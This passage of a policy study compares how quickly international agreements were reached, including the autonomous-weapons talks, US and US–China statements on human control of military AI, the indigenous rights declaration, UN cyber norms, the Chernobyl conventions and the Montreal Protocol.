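Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the CCW talks and negotiate elsewhere. The CCW has produced no new restriction on a type of weapon for about thirty years. In 2007 a group of governments led by Norway began separate talks on cluster munitions, and they adopted a treaty fifteen months later, in May 2008. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, cites cluster munitions as the precedent for avoiding the consensus rule. But the United States, Russia and China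 have not joined that treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Russia has argued that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive.

The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but sponsors still faced pressure to compromise there at first. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the resolution did not open negotiations because a few states, above all the United States, vigorously opposed them. The sponsors had the votes, but they apparently preferred a weaker resolution to one that the United States would reject. By October 2026 they had stopped making that concession, and the United States voted against their resolution.

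If the parties adopt a protocol in November 2028, it will enter into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, as the CCW requires. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate. If all 66 set out to join and each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the twentieth acceptance would come after about 3.6 years on average, and the protocol would take effect around the end of 2032. That would be eighteen years after the first meeting, and about six of those years would depend on steps the parties have not yet begun.

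### The American declaration of 2023

The United States took a quicker route while the Geneva talks went on. On 16 February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. American officials had written it alone, and no other country had endorsed it. They then consulted other governments, revised the text and relaunched it in November. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that about thirty countries had joined. By late 2024 the State Department listed nearly sixty endorsers.

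Governments that endorse the declaration accept that military AI must comply with international law. They also agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train the people who operate such systems, test the systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is broader than the Geneva talks because it covers all military AI, including software that only advises commanders. But it prohibits nothing, so a state can endorse it without giving up any weapon.

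Much of the text resembles rules the Pentagon had already made for its own forces, which saved drafting time and meant that the United States gave up very little. The February version would have had states keep human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, but the November revision, which the endorsers joined, weakened the text by leaving this out.

The declaration could grow because a government could join by notifying Washington, without anyone else's consent. Endorsers held their first joint meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and divided further work among groups on testing, accountability and oversight. Unlike the AI summits, the declaration therefore had a set of participants who kept working from the same text. Its continued growth, though, depended on one government's willingness to run the process.

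The declaration took nine months from first publication to relaunch, while the elements agreed in Geneva took 34. The comparison favors the declaration unfairly, because China and Russia never endorsed it, and the Geneva talks needed their agreement. The Geneva experts were also working on something that might become law, including a definition of the weapons, while the Americans could keep their definition general. Still, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed the declaration, which contains much of the 2019 principles. For those governments, the non-binding form and a drafter who could ignore objections did bring agreement quickly.

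### Understandings between presidents

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further on nuclear weapons, in an even shorter form, when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department had publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The two presidents signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own written account of the meeting, in closely matching words that others could later quote to hold either of them to it.

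Presidents Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader and much vaguer understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed it in a television interview the next day, while Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". Press reports mention no written text. The Epoch Times asked the White House for comment but had received none by publication (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

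Bessent's wording varied within the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An army that let software choose individual targets within an operation that a general had approved would violate the first version but not the second. Neither version defines "involved," which could mean approving each strike, being able to stop one, or signing an order at the start.

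The Chinese account also differs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relayed a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". His proposal concerned AI in general, and the quoted words contain no military commitment. The two statements are compatible, and Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, but other governments cannot tell from public sources what China promised.

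An unwritten understanding like this needs almost no drafting, but that saves little compared with a declaration. In the invented example used earlier, the declaration was worth 17 over five years. Removing all delay and contracting costs would raise this to 20, but the gain would disappear if the vaguer deal achieved 3.4 a year instead of 4. Governments that already use short political texts therefore have little to save by leaving an agreement unwritten, and they can easily lose more than that if the agreement achieves less.

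That leaves mostly each side's own interest to rely on. Neither president is likely to want software to start a war without him, so both may keep the understanding because they would have behaved that way anyway. In that case it is reliable but changes little. It would matter more if one army came to believe that letting machines decide faster would win battles. Each government would then need to know whether the other was keeping its word, and neither has an obvious way to find out, because a person's approval of an attack that software recommended, unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, cannot be seen from outside.

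Reputation is a second support for the promise, but a weak one, because the military part is public only through one government's description of the agreement, and China could dispute the details without openly going back on anything. Repeated contact may help more. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, have met to set up a dialogue in which each country can warn the other of AI threats. Officials could use the dialogue to settle what "major" and "involved" mean, which the presidents did not negotiate.

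### Did the form matter, or only the content?

A simpler explanation for the cases so far might be that the Geneva talks are slow because major military powers do not want limits on autonomous weapons and would resist a declaration as firmly as a treaty.

| Text | Time taken | Who agreed | How it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven guiding principles, 2019 | 35 months from the creation of the expert group | CCW parties, by consensus | Written, non-binding |
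| US-led declaration, November 2023 | 9 months from first publication | About 30 states, later nearly 60 | Written, non-binding |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No public starting date | United States and China | A sentence in each government's account |
| Elements of an instrument, September 2026 | 34 months from the mandate | CCW expert group, by consensus | Written, legal nature left open |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | No public starting date | United States and China, by the American account | Spoken remarks |

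The best evidence for this explanation comes from 2018. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration on human control as an alternative to a treaty, and many states supported it. But Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed work on a treaty "or any other new measures", and the consensus rule blocked the declaration as well as the treaty, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018).

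The explanation fits Russia well, because no choice of legal form would have made it agree quickly to new limits. In November 2023 it voted in committee against a resolution that asked for little more than a report on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It has also opposed several later non-binding resolutions, and it says existing law is enough.

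Other governments do care about the form. Antena 3 reported that in November 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey argued for a non-binding accord and against a new binding law. It also described European and NATO states in general as open to a protocol, so it is unclear how firm each position was. South Korea's position was still a change from 2018, when it opposed any new measure. The events of autumn 2026 also suggest that form matters. In September the experts agreed on the elements by consensus, leaving their legal nature open, but in November the parties could not agree to turn them into a treaty. The elements were thinner than many states had wanted, so disagreement over content had already had some effect.

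The United States' position is the hardest to interpret. It opposed any new measure in 2018, preferred a non-binding text in 2021 and published its own declaration in 2023. In 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a General Assembly resolution that only convened informal exchanges on military AI. It also voted with Russia, Britain and France against a demand for human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The American, British and French governments had already accepted human control over nuclear decisions in their own statements. A government may therefore reject a text because of who wrote it or what else is in it, even if it has accepted the central idea elsewhere.

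For the Geneva conference, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted binding rules within one year. Five years is longer than the Geneva experts spent on their elements and more than six times as long as the US declaration took, so legal form alone can't explain the proposal. A non-binding text is quick only if the states writing it want it to be, and the consensus rule lets the least eager state set the pace.

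The American delegates in Geneva did at least look for a statement that everyone could accept, and diplomats contrasted this with Russia's conduct. The Americans told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that same week, but they declined to commit to a binding treaty. Shaffer and Pollack warned that states can use soft law to weaken support for binding rules, and the unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi was available for that purpose within two days.

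## Declarations that took a decade or more: indigenous rights and cyber norms

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples took 22 years, and the UN's voluntary norms on how states should behave in cyberspace took eleven. Both took longer than the five years that the United States proposed for a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. Neither text needed ratification. In both cases, governments argued longest over passages that touched on binding law or that they thought might one day acquire legal force.

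### From a working group to a vote

In August 1982 a UN working group on indigenous populations met for the first time, and participants raised the idea of a declaration. Three years later, the sub-commission on discrimination and minorities, which had set up the group, formally requested one. According to the United Nations' account of the drafting, the group's chair, Erica-Irene Daes, submitted a first draft in 1988, and the group agreed on a final text at its eleventh session, in 1993. The group's five members were independent experts who worked closely with indigenous organisations. Governments commented on the drafts but did not have to agree to them.

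In 1995 the UN Commission on Human Rights created a second working group, open to all states, to prepare a text that the General Assembly could adopt by the end of 2004. This group also held eleven sessions. Shortly before the deadline it had agreed on only two of the draft's 45 articles, according to Cultural Survival, an advocacy group for indigenous peoples. One gave every indigenous person the right to a nationality, and the other extended the declaration's rights equally to men and women. Bellier points out in *The Declaration of the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* that both concerned individual rights, which governments found much easier to accept than group rights.

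| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write the draft | August 1985 to August 1993 | 8 years |
| UN bodies review it and create a second group | August 1993 to July 1995 | 1 year 11 months |
| Governments bargain by consensus | July 1995 to February 2006 | 10 years 7 months |
| The chair's version goes to a vote | February 2006 to September 2007 | 1 year 7 months |

Sixty-nine governments attended the last session of the ten-year negotiations on indigenous rights, according to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Human rights and indigenous issues* (2006). More governments took part in UNESCO's much shorter talks on AI, so the number of states does not explain the delay.

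Delegations made more progress in the second group's last session than in the previous ten. Norway's delegate reported that 21 articles could form the basis of a provisional agreement. But delegations still disagreed over the word "collective" in two articles and "spirituality" in another, and four articles on land remained open. The chair, Luis-Enrique Chávez of Peru, then wrote his own compromise on the open points and submitted the whole text as a final version.

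From then on the supporters relied on votes. The UN's new Human Rights Council adopted the text in June 2006. African states, worried about the wording on self-determination and the lack of a definition of "indigenous", won a postponement in the General Assembly later that year. They carried the key amendment by 82 votes to 67, according to *Process to Adopt the Declaration*, a page from the UN's social affairs department (UN DESA). In early September 2007 the 67 sponsors agreed on changes with the 53 African states. On 13 September the Assembly adopted the declaration by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it.

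### Peoples, land and consent

Bellier reports that some governments would accept "indigenous people" in the declaration but not "indigenous peoples". Two binding UN covenants of 1966 open by declaring that "all peoples" have the right of self-determination, including the right to determine their political status. Some governments feared that if the declaration recognised indigenous groups as peoples in that sense, a group could claim a right to secede. France also objected that its constitution recognises only one French people.

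The compromise of September 2007 addressed the fear of secession by revising article 46 so that nobody could use the right of self-determination to break up a state. Japan welcomed this change when it explained its vote in favour. Argentina, which had abstained in the Human Rights Council, said the efforts to reconcile self-determination with territorial integrity had allowed it to vote yes.

No compromise wording settled the dispute over land. Article 26 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them rights over land that they have traditionally owned, occupied or used. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, New Zealand's ambassador, Rosemary Banks, told the Assembly that this could cover her entire country, including land that other citizens now lawfully owned. She also objected to articles 19 and 32, on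 consent, which the four states that voted against the declaration read as a veto over legislation and the use of natural resources. Les Malezer, who chaired the Global Indigenous Caucus, replied that the declaration contained no new human rights, only rights that the UN had already approved and that governments had denied to indigenous peoples.

The United States also complained about the procedure because states had never discussed the chair's version together. Moving from consensus to a majority vote saved time, but it left out four states whose laws and land claims the text directly concerned. One of the four, the United States, reversed its position under President Obama and described the declaration as not legally binding but having "both moral and political force", according to the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples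 Background*.

### Why governments bargained as if the text would bind them

Everyone involved agreed that the declaration would not be a treaty, but in his speech before the vote Australia's ambassador, Robert Hill, still denied that anyone could cite it as evidence of customary international law or base a legal claim on it. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires them to. Canada had made a similar denial when it voted against the text in the Human Rights Council, according to Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada. These denials suggest that both governments thought lawyers might use the declaration despite its status.

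States had reason to worry that a declaration on indigenous rights could lead to binding law. *The Role of Soft Law in the International Legal System* (Barelli, 2009) describes two ways this can happen. A declaration can be the first step towards a treaty, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was for the covenants of 1966. In 2005 the UN's human rights commissioner and the first working group had already proposed that states consider a binding instrument on indigenous rights. A declaration can also contribute to customary law, since the International Court of Justice has held that General Assembly resolutions, though not binding, can provide evidence that a customary rule exists or is emerging.

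Within weeks of the vote, Anaya and Wiessner (2007) argued in *The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* that important parts of the declaration restated customary law. By the following summer Anaya was the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights. Barelli, who supports the declaration, thought it premature to regard all or large parts of the text as custom, but he argued that the four votes against the declaration did not prevent custom from forming.

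Before the vote, opponents had already seen non-binding texts cited as sources of rights. In a May 2006 statement published by the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, Australia, New Zealand and the United States disputed a claim that indigenous peoples already had a right to free, prior and informed consent, objecting that some of the sources for this right were non-binding or still under discussion. If the new declaration contained the same right, supporters would have a much stronger source to cite.

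Governments were also concerned about being judged by the declaration, whatever its legal force. Banks (2006), in *Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, a statement for the same three governments, accepted that the declaration would be "aspirational" but wanted a standard "against which all States can be measured". Hill likewise expected others to judge Australia by the text. A government with active land claims and independent courts had more to lose from such judgments than one that planned to ignore the declaration. Banks told the Assembly in 2007 that many of the states voting in favour could not implement the text either. She had an interest in saying so, but if she was right, it would help explain why so many governments could vote yes so easily.

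The same concern had shaped American drafting for years, including on a separate declaration for the Americas. In its *Comments of the United States on the draft Inter-American Declaration* (1996), the US State Department asked that the word "rights" cover only duties that people could enforce in law. American officials also replaced "shall" with "should" throughout. Both changes would make it harder for a court to treat the text as law.

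### A treaty on the same subject

States completed a treaty on indigenous peoples while experts were still drafting the declaration. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 169 in 1989, four years after the request for the declaration and eighteen years before the vote on it. Its drafters used the word "peoples" but added a clause saying that the term had no implications for rights under international law. They also did not recognise a right of self-determination, and so avoided the question that took up much of the time spent negotiating the declaration.

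ILO Convention 169 was binding and quicker to adopt, but Barelli reports that only 20 states had ratified it by 2009. When the ILO drafted an earlier convention in the 1950s, many governments asked for a recommendation instead. The ILO refused, and 27 states eventually ratified that convention. Barelli concludes that governments would have resisted a binding UN text even more strongly than they resisted the declaration. He may be right, but the history of Convention 169 suggests that they could also have agreed on a weak treaty and then declined to ratify it.

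Barelli also sees an advantage in the non-binding form, which let indigenous representatives take part throughout the negotiations. States usually exclude outsiders from the decisive stages of treaty talks. Barelli credits the representatives with keeping self-determination and land rights in the text, but their participation probably added to the delay. Governments would have found it easier to agree on something weaker without them, and the representatives had reason to hold firm because they wanted a text they could use against governments that broke it.

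### Seventeen years of cyber norms

A defence and technology adviser outlines the cyber process in a column in The Indian Express. The UN convened its first group of governmental experts on the subject in 2004, and successive groups spent about a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace. The 2015 group added eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour, which the General Assembly endorsed. For example, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or emergency response teams, should cooperate when others ask for help, and should report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

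The next group, in 2016 and 2017, deadlocked over self-defence and international humanitarian law (the laws of war). The argument had moved from whether the law applies to how it applies, which raised the stakes. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, so governments that accept this right in cyberspace also accept that some computer attacks could justify a military response. Applying the laws of war could likewise make cyberattacks look like an accepted method of fighting. The experts' report would not have bound any state, but it would have recorded how rival powers interpreted rules that already bound them.

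The deadlock also left the 2015 norms harder to interpret. Under one of them, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for "wrongful" acts in cyberspace. In international law an act is wrongful if it breaches a state's obligations, so governments that disagree about those obligations will also disagree about what they should do under the voluntary norm.

In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel groups, a Russian-sponsored working group open to every UN member and a new US-backed group of experts. Governments that had never had a seat in the expert groups could now reopen questions those groups had settled. Both groups reaffirmed the same eleven norms in 2021, so six years of further work had won the norms wider support without adding to them. A permanent UN mechanism, also non-binding, has since replaced the open working group. Governments should no longer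 have to contest who convenes the next round, though they can continue their dispute about self-defence and the laws of war there.

The contrast between 2015 and 2017 suggests that legal stakes mattered, since the subject moved closer to binding law while the forum and the non-binding form stayed the same. This is weak evidence on its own, because relations between Washington and Moscow had also deteriorated. The voluntary norms were also slow, coming eleven years after the first group met, although that period includes the gaps between groups.

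### Hardening and disagreement

A government may bargain hard over a text even if it thinks the text is unlikely to become law. In an invented example, a disputed phrase costs a government 1 a year if the text remains political and 10 a year if courts begin to apply it. If the government puts the chance of the second outcome at one in five, the expected cost is 2.8 a year, almost three times the cost of a purely political promise. The phrase may also last for decades, and Fearon argues that durable deals give both sides more reason to hold out. The experts in the autonomous weapons talks faced a similar prospect, since the elements they were negotiating might one day become a protocol.

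Expecting a text to acquire legal force doesn't always slow its negotiation. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system quickly, even though its delegates could reasonably expect EU legislators to copy the wording into the AI Act. Governments disagreed much less about what counts as an AI system than about who owns the land in the indigenous rights negotiations. A declaration loses most of its speed when states both expect it to acquire legal force and want different things from it. Governments had little reason to expect this of the Bletchley Declaration, since it created no rights that anyone could take to court.

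Drafters can lower the stakes by adding a sentence that denies any legal effect or by replacing "shall" with "should". For the indigenous declaration, that would probably have shortened the talks and won over some opponents, but it would also have removed much of what the supporters wanted. After the vote, Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, who chaired the UN's forum on indigenous issues, asked governments not to play down the declaration and said it should be read together with existing international law.

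## Treaties agreed in months: the Chernobyl conventions and the Montreal Protocol

Governments spent 22 years negotiating the declaration on indigenous rights, but in 1986 they drafted and adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. A year later, after less than ten months of formal talks, they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to binding limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All three treaties were legally binding, so something other than legal form must explain why they were agreed so quickly.

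### From the accident to a treaty in force

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until two days later, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have two agreements drafted, one requiring states to report accidents whose radiation might cross a border and the other making it easier to send help.

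The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains both draft conventions and the minutes of the session that approved them. Experts from 62 states met for less than four weeks and adopted the texts by consensus. The agency's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, then adopted them at a special session.

| Step | Date | Days since the mandate |
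|---|---|---|
| The board asks for drafts | 21 May 1986 | 0 |
| Experts start work | 21 July 1986 | 61 |
| Experts agree on both texts | 15 August 1986 | 86 |
| The General Conference adopts them | 26 September 1986 | 128 |
| The notification convention enters into force | 27 October 1986 | 159 |
| The assistance convention enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 281 |

The two Chernobyl conventions took 19 fewer days to negotiate than the Bletchley Declaration, with more than twice as many states taking part. The notification convention was binding on its first parties 159 days after the mandate, only 12 days more than it took to produce the non-binding declaration.

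### Guidelines that served as a draft

The experts had two sets of non-binding IAEA guidelines to work from. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) came out of a February 1982 request by the IAEA's board for a study of how states could help each other after a nuclear accident. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), published that January, contained the recommendations of a second group, with experts from 19 states, which met in May 1984 to consider when and how a state should warn its neighbours.

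Much of the notification convention closely follows the 1985 guidelines. An accident is reportable under the guidelines if it could release radioactive material that "might transcend or has transcended an international boundary" and could be of "radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the convention uses the same test in slightly different words. The guidelines list seven kinds of information states should send in an emergency, such as the nature of the accident, the weather and the protective measures taken. Article 5 includes all seven and adds the likely cause and a forecast of how the release will develop. Both texts call for contact points that can be reached at any hour.

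Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, cites the 1985 guidelines as an example of soft law that serves as the first step towards a treaty, and says they formed the basis for the convention's rapid adoption. The contents list of an IAEA legal volume shows that the agency later printed both sets of guidelines among the negotiating papers, next to two working drafts.

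Work on nuclear emergencies had started even earlier. In *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin, Watanabe traces it to a 1959 plan for sending help after accidents. The four Nordic states and the IAEA signed an assistance agreement in 1963, the agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and several European countries concluded bilateral ones from 1977.

The two conventions took 55 months, counting from the board's request of February 1982. The Council of Europe's AI convention took 56 months, counting from the creation of its first committee. Starting the nuclear count in 1982 exaggerates the effort behind those texts, because small groups of experts wrote the guidelines in a few meetings. Even so, governments had settled most of the technical questions before the accident, while little was at stake.

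The Soviet Union was one of the 19 states that helped write the 1985 guidelines. When the Chernobyl accident happened fifteen months later, in April 1986, it did not warn its neighbours, who discovered the fallout themselves. This broke no commitment, because the guidelines only advised neighbouring states that might want to make formal arrangements with each other. The accident gave governments a reason to turn the advice into a general duty.

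### Narrow duties and a dispute over weapons

The conventions require little of their parties in ordinary times. A state must name its contact points, report any accident and answer questions from affected countries. Under the assistance convention, a government that receives a request for help must promptly decide and say whether it can provide any, but it does not have to send anything. It can also opt out of the clauses on legal immunity for foreign teams, liability for damage and taking disputes to court. A government worried about one of these points could therefore exempt itself instead of delaying the talks.

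Most states also had similar interests. Almost any of them might need a warning from a neighbour, and a state that gave one would lose little, so most governments had little reason to hold out.

Nuclear weapons were the exception. Seven states, including Iran, France, India and Japan, wanted the duty to report to cover every nuclear accident. The United States objected on national security grounds. Until the day before the final session, its expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons.

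On the last day, the chairman, the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, found a compromise. A new Article 3 says that states "may notify" accidents that fall outside the duty to notify. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily, and Iran dropped its threat to block the consensus. Italy, which wanted states to report any significant release even if it stayed within their borders, declined to join the consensus on scope and reserved its position until September. It had signed the convention by August 1987.

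The experts reached agreement by putting a voluntary clause in a binding treaty and leaving the nuclear powers to fill the gap with political declarations. They could have spent years on the question of nuclear weapons, as delegates in Geneva later did on autonomous weapons. The American expert said his government had changed its position because national leaders had called for the conventions, the public urgently wanted them, and failing to compromise would have been irresponsible. In this case at least, the shock of the accident changed a government's instructions to its negotiators.

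The quick negotiations left some work for later. Sweden's expert welcomed binding obligations of a kind that was new among so many states, but he called the terms rather general and expected neighbouring states to set precise trigger levels in their own agreements. A law journal note, *Chernobyl*, recommended amending the notification convention to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents. Quick treaties can postpone contracting costs much as declarations do.

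### Three states were enough

Each convention entered into force thirty days after three states had consented to be bound. A government could consent by signature alone if its law allowed. Three did so on the day the notification convention opened for signature (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986), so its ratification time was 31 days, the shortest the rules allowed.

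The assistance convention had the same threshold but took five months to enter into force, because its third consent came only in late January 1987. Its clauses on immunity and liability probably gave ministries more to check.

A treaty with three parties is of limited use against fallout, so wider membership also mattered, and it came fairly quickly. Watanabe lists 68 states that had signed or ratified the notification convention by 18 August 1987, including the Soviet Union and the United States. The convention now has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

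Article 13 also allowed provisional application, so a government could start sending warnings while its parliament was still considering the treaty.

### Slower treaties from the same agency

The IAEA did not always work this fast. It issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1972, and governments adopted a convention on the subject in 1979. According to Watanabe, that convention needed 21 ratifications and entered into force only in February 1987. Governments had an experienced organisation and earlier non-binding recommendations, but no accident hurried them and the ratification threshold was much higher.

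Chernobyl also led to slower treaties. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, eight years after the accident. Boyle notes that it turned the main elements of the IAEA's existing safety standards into binding articles, so negotiators again had non-binding texts to build on. But the convention covered how governments license and supervise their own reactors at all times, and many were unwilling to accept international control over that. Governments settled for general principles and meetings at which the parties review each other's reports. Work on rules for compensating victims of nuclear accidents began in 1988 and lasted until 2004, partly because it raised the question of whose taxpayers would pay.

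All these negotiations followed the same accident and involved the same agency and mostly the same governments. The quick conventions dealt with warning and assistance, which required little of states, while the slower ones dealt with domestic regulation and money. The shock of the accident had also faded by the time the slower talks began, so subject matter may not explain the whole difference in speed.

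### Nine months to the Montreal Protocol

Alarm about the ozone layer grew more slowly than alarm about Chernobyl. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

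Formal talks on limits opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nine and a half months later. The process took more than five and a half years if counted from the first meeting of experts on the ozone convention, in January 1982. As with the nuclear conventions, much of the legal and scientific preparation was complete before the final talks began.

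Unlike the nuclear conventions, the protocol imposed real costs on industry. The 1987 text, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, required each party to halve its production and consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels in stages. American negotiators had wanted deeper cuts, and the European Community had preferred a cap on production. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to consult.

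The Montreal Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, fifteen and a half months after it opened for signature. It needed only eleven ratifications, but the ratifying countries had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so it could not take effect without the largest consumers. Parties also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of entry into force, which gave governments whose companies traded in the gases a commercial reason to ratify early.

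### How an adjustment becomes binding

Negotiators in 1987 did not know whether a 50 per cent cut would be enough, so they included a procedure, called an adjustment, for changing the figure. Expert panels assess the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes at least every four years. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, any proposal based on their work must reach the parties six months before the meeting that will consider it.

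At the meeting the parties must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few large consumers could block a change. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced the consumption condition, according to the text published by the UN Environment Programme. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that the protocol gives special treatment and a majority of all the other parties.

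Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 developing countries and 40 others. A proposed adjustment needs at least 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. If 20 of the others voted against it, it would fail even with 130 votes in favour. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but the rule still affects the bargaining because a single government cannot block a proposal by refusing to agree.

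The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then notifies all parties of the decision. It binds every party six months after the notice, including any that voted against it, according to the provision quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Governments don't have to ratify adjustments, because they agreed to the procedure when they ratified the protocol. A party that can't accept the result has to withdraw from the protocol, which takes at least a year.

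The parties made such a change in Vienna on 7 December 1995, when they lowered the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. The protocol caps each developed country's consumption of HCFCs at the amount it used in 1989 plus a percentage of its 1989 consumption of CFCs, both weighted by how much ozone they destroy. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the parties cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. For a hypothetical country that used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800.

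The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), the depositary's notice, gives 5 August 1996 as the date the change took effect for all parties. That was eight months after the vote and six months after the notice went out.

Parties have used adjustments for much larger changes. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995 and 1997.

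The possibility of adjustment may also have made the first agreement easier to reach. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer over terms they expect to last, and the negotiators in Montreal knew that the parties would revisit the figure within a few years. The clause could also have made a government that feared repeated tightening more reluctant, because it would be agreeing to future limits it had not seen. Restricting adjustments to chemicals already listed in the protocol made that risk easier to accept.

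### Amendments to the same treaty

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment under the procedure in the ozone convention. A two-thirds majority can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. By default, two-thirds of all parties must ratify it before it takes effect, though the parties have usually lowered this threshold to twenty ratifications.

At several meetings, the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment together. A United Nations notice records both from Montreal in September 1997, under two different articles, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* does the same for Copenhagen in 1992. At these meetings the same governments decided on the same subject on the same day, which comes close to the comparison that is hard to find among declarations and treaties.

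| Meeting | Adjustments take effect | Amendment enters into force |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | After 8 months | After 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | After 10 months | After 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | After 9 months | After 26 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | After 8 months | After 27 months |

The adjustments took about nine months on average to enter into force after adoption, and the amendments about two years. The gap was wider in practice, because an amendment bound only about twenty states when it entered into force, while an adjustment bound every party. Amendments also raised somewhat harder questions, since they introduced new chemicals and obligations, but that affects the bargaining before adoption more than the wait after it.

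The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali on 15 October 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019), it took effect for Canada on 1 January 2019, the earliest date the amendment allowed. The United States joined only in October 2022, six years after helping to negotiate it.

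### Opt-out amendments and provisional application

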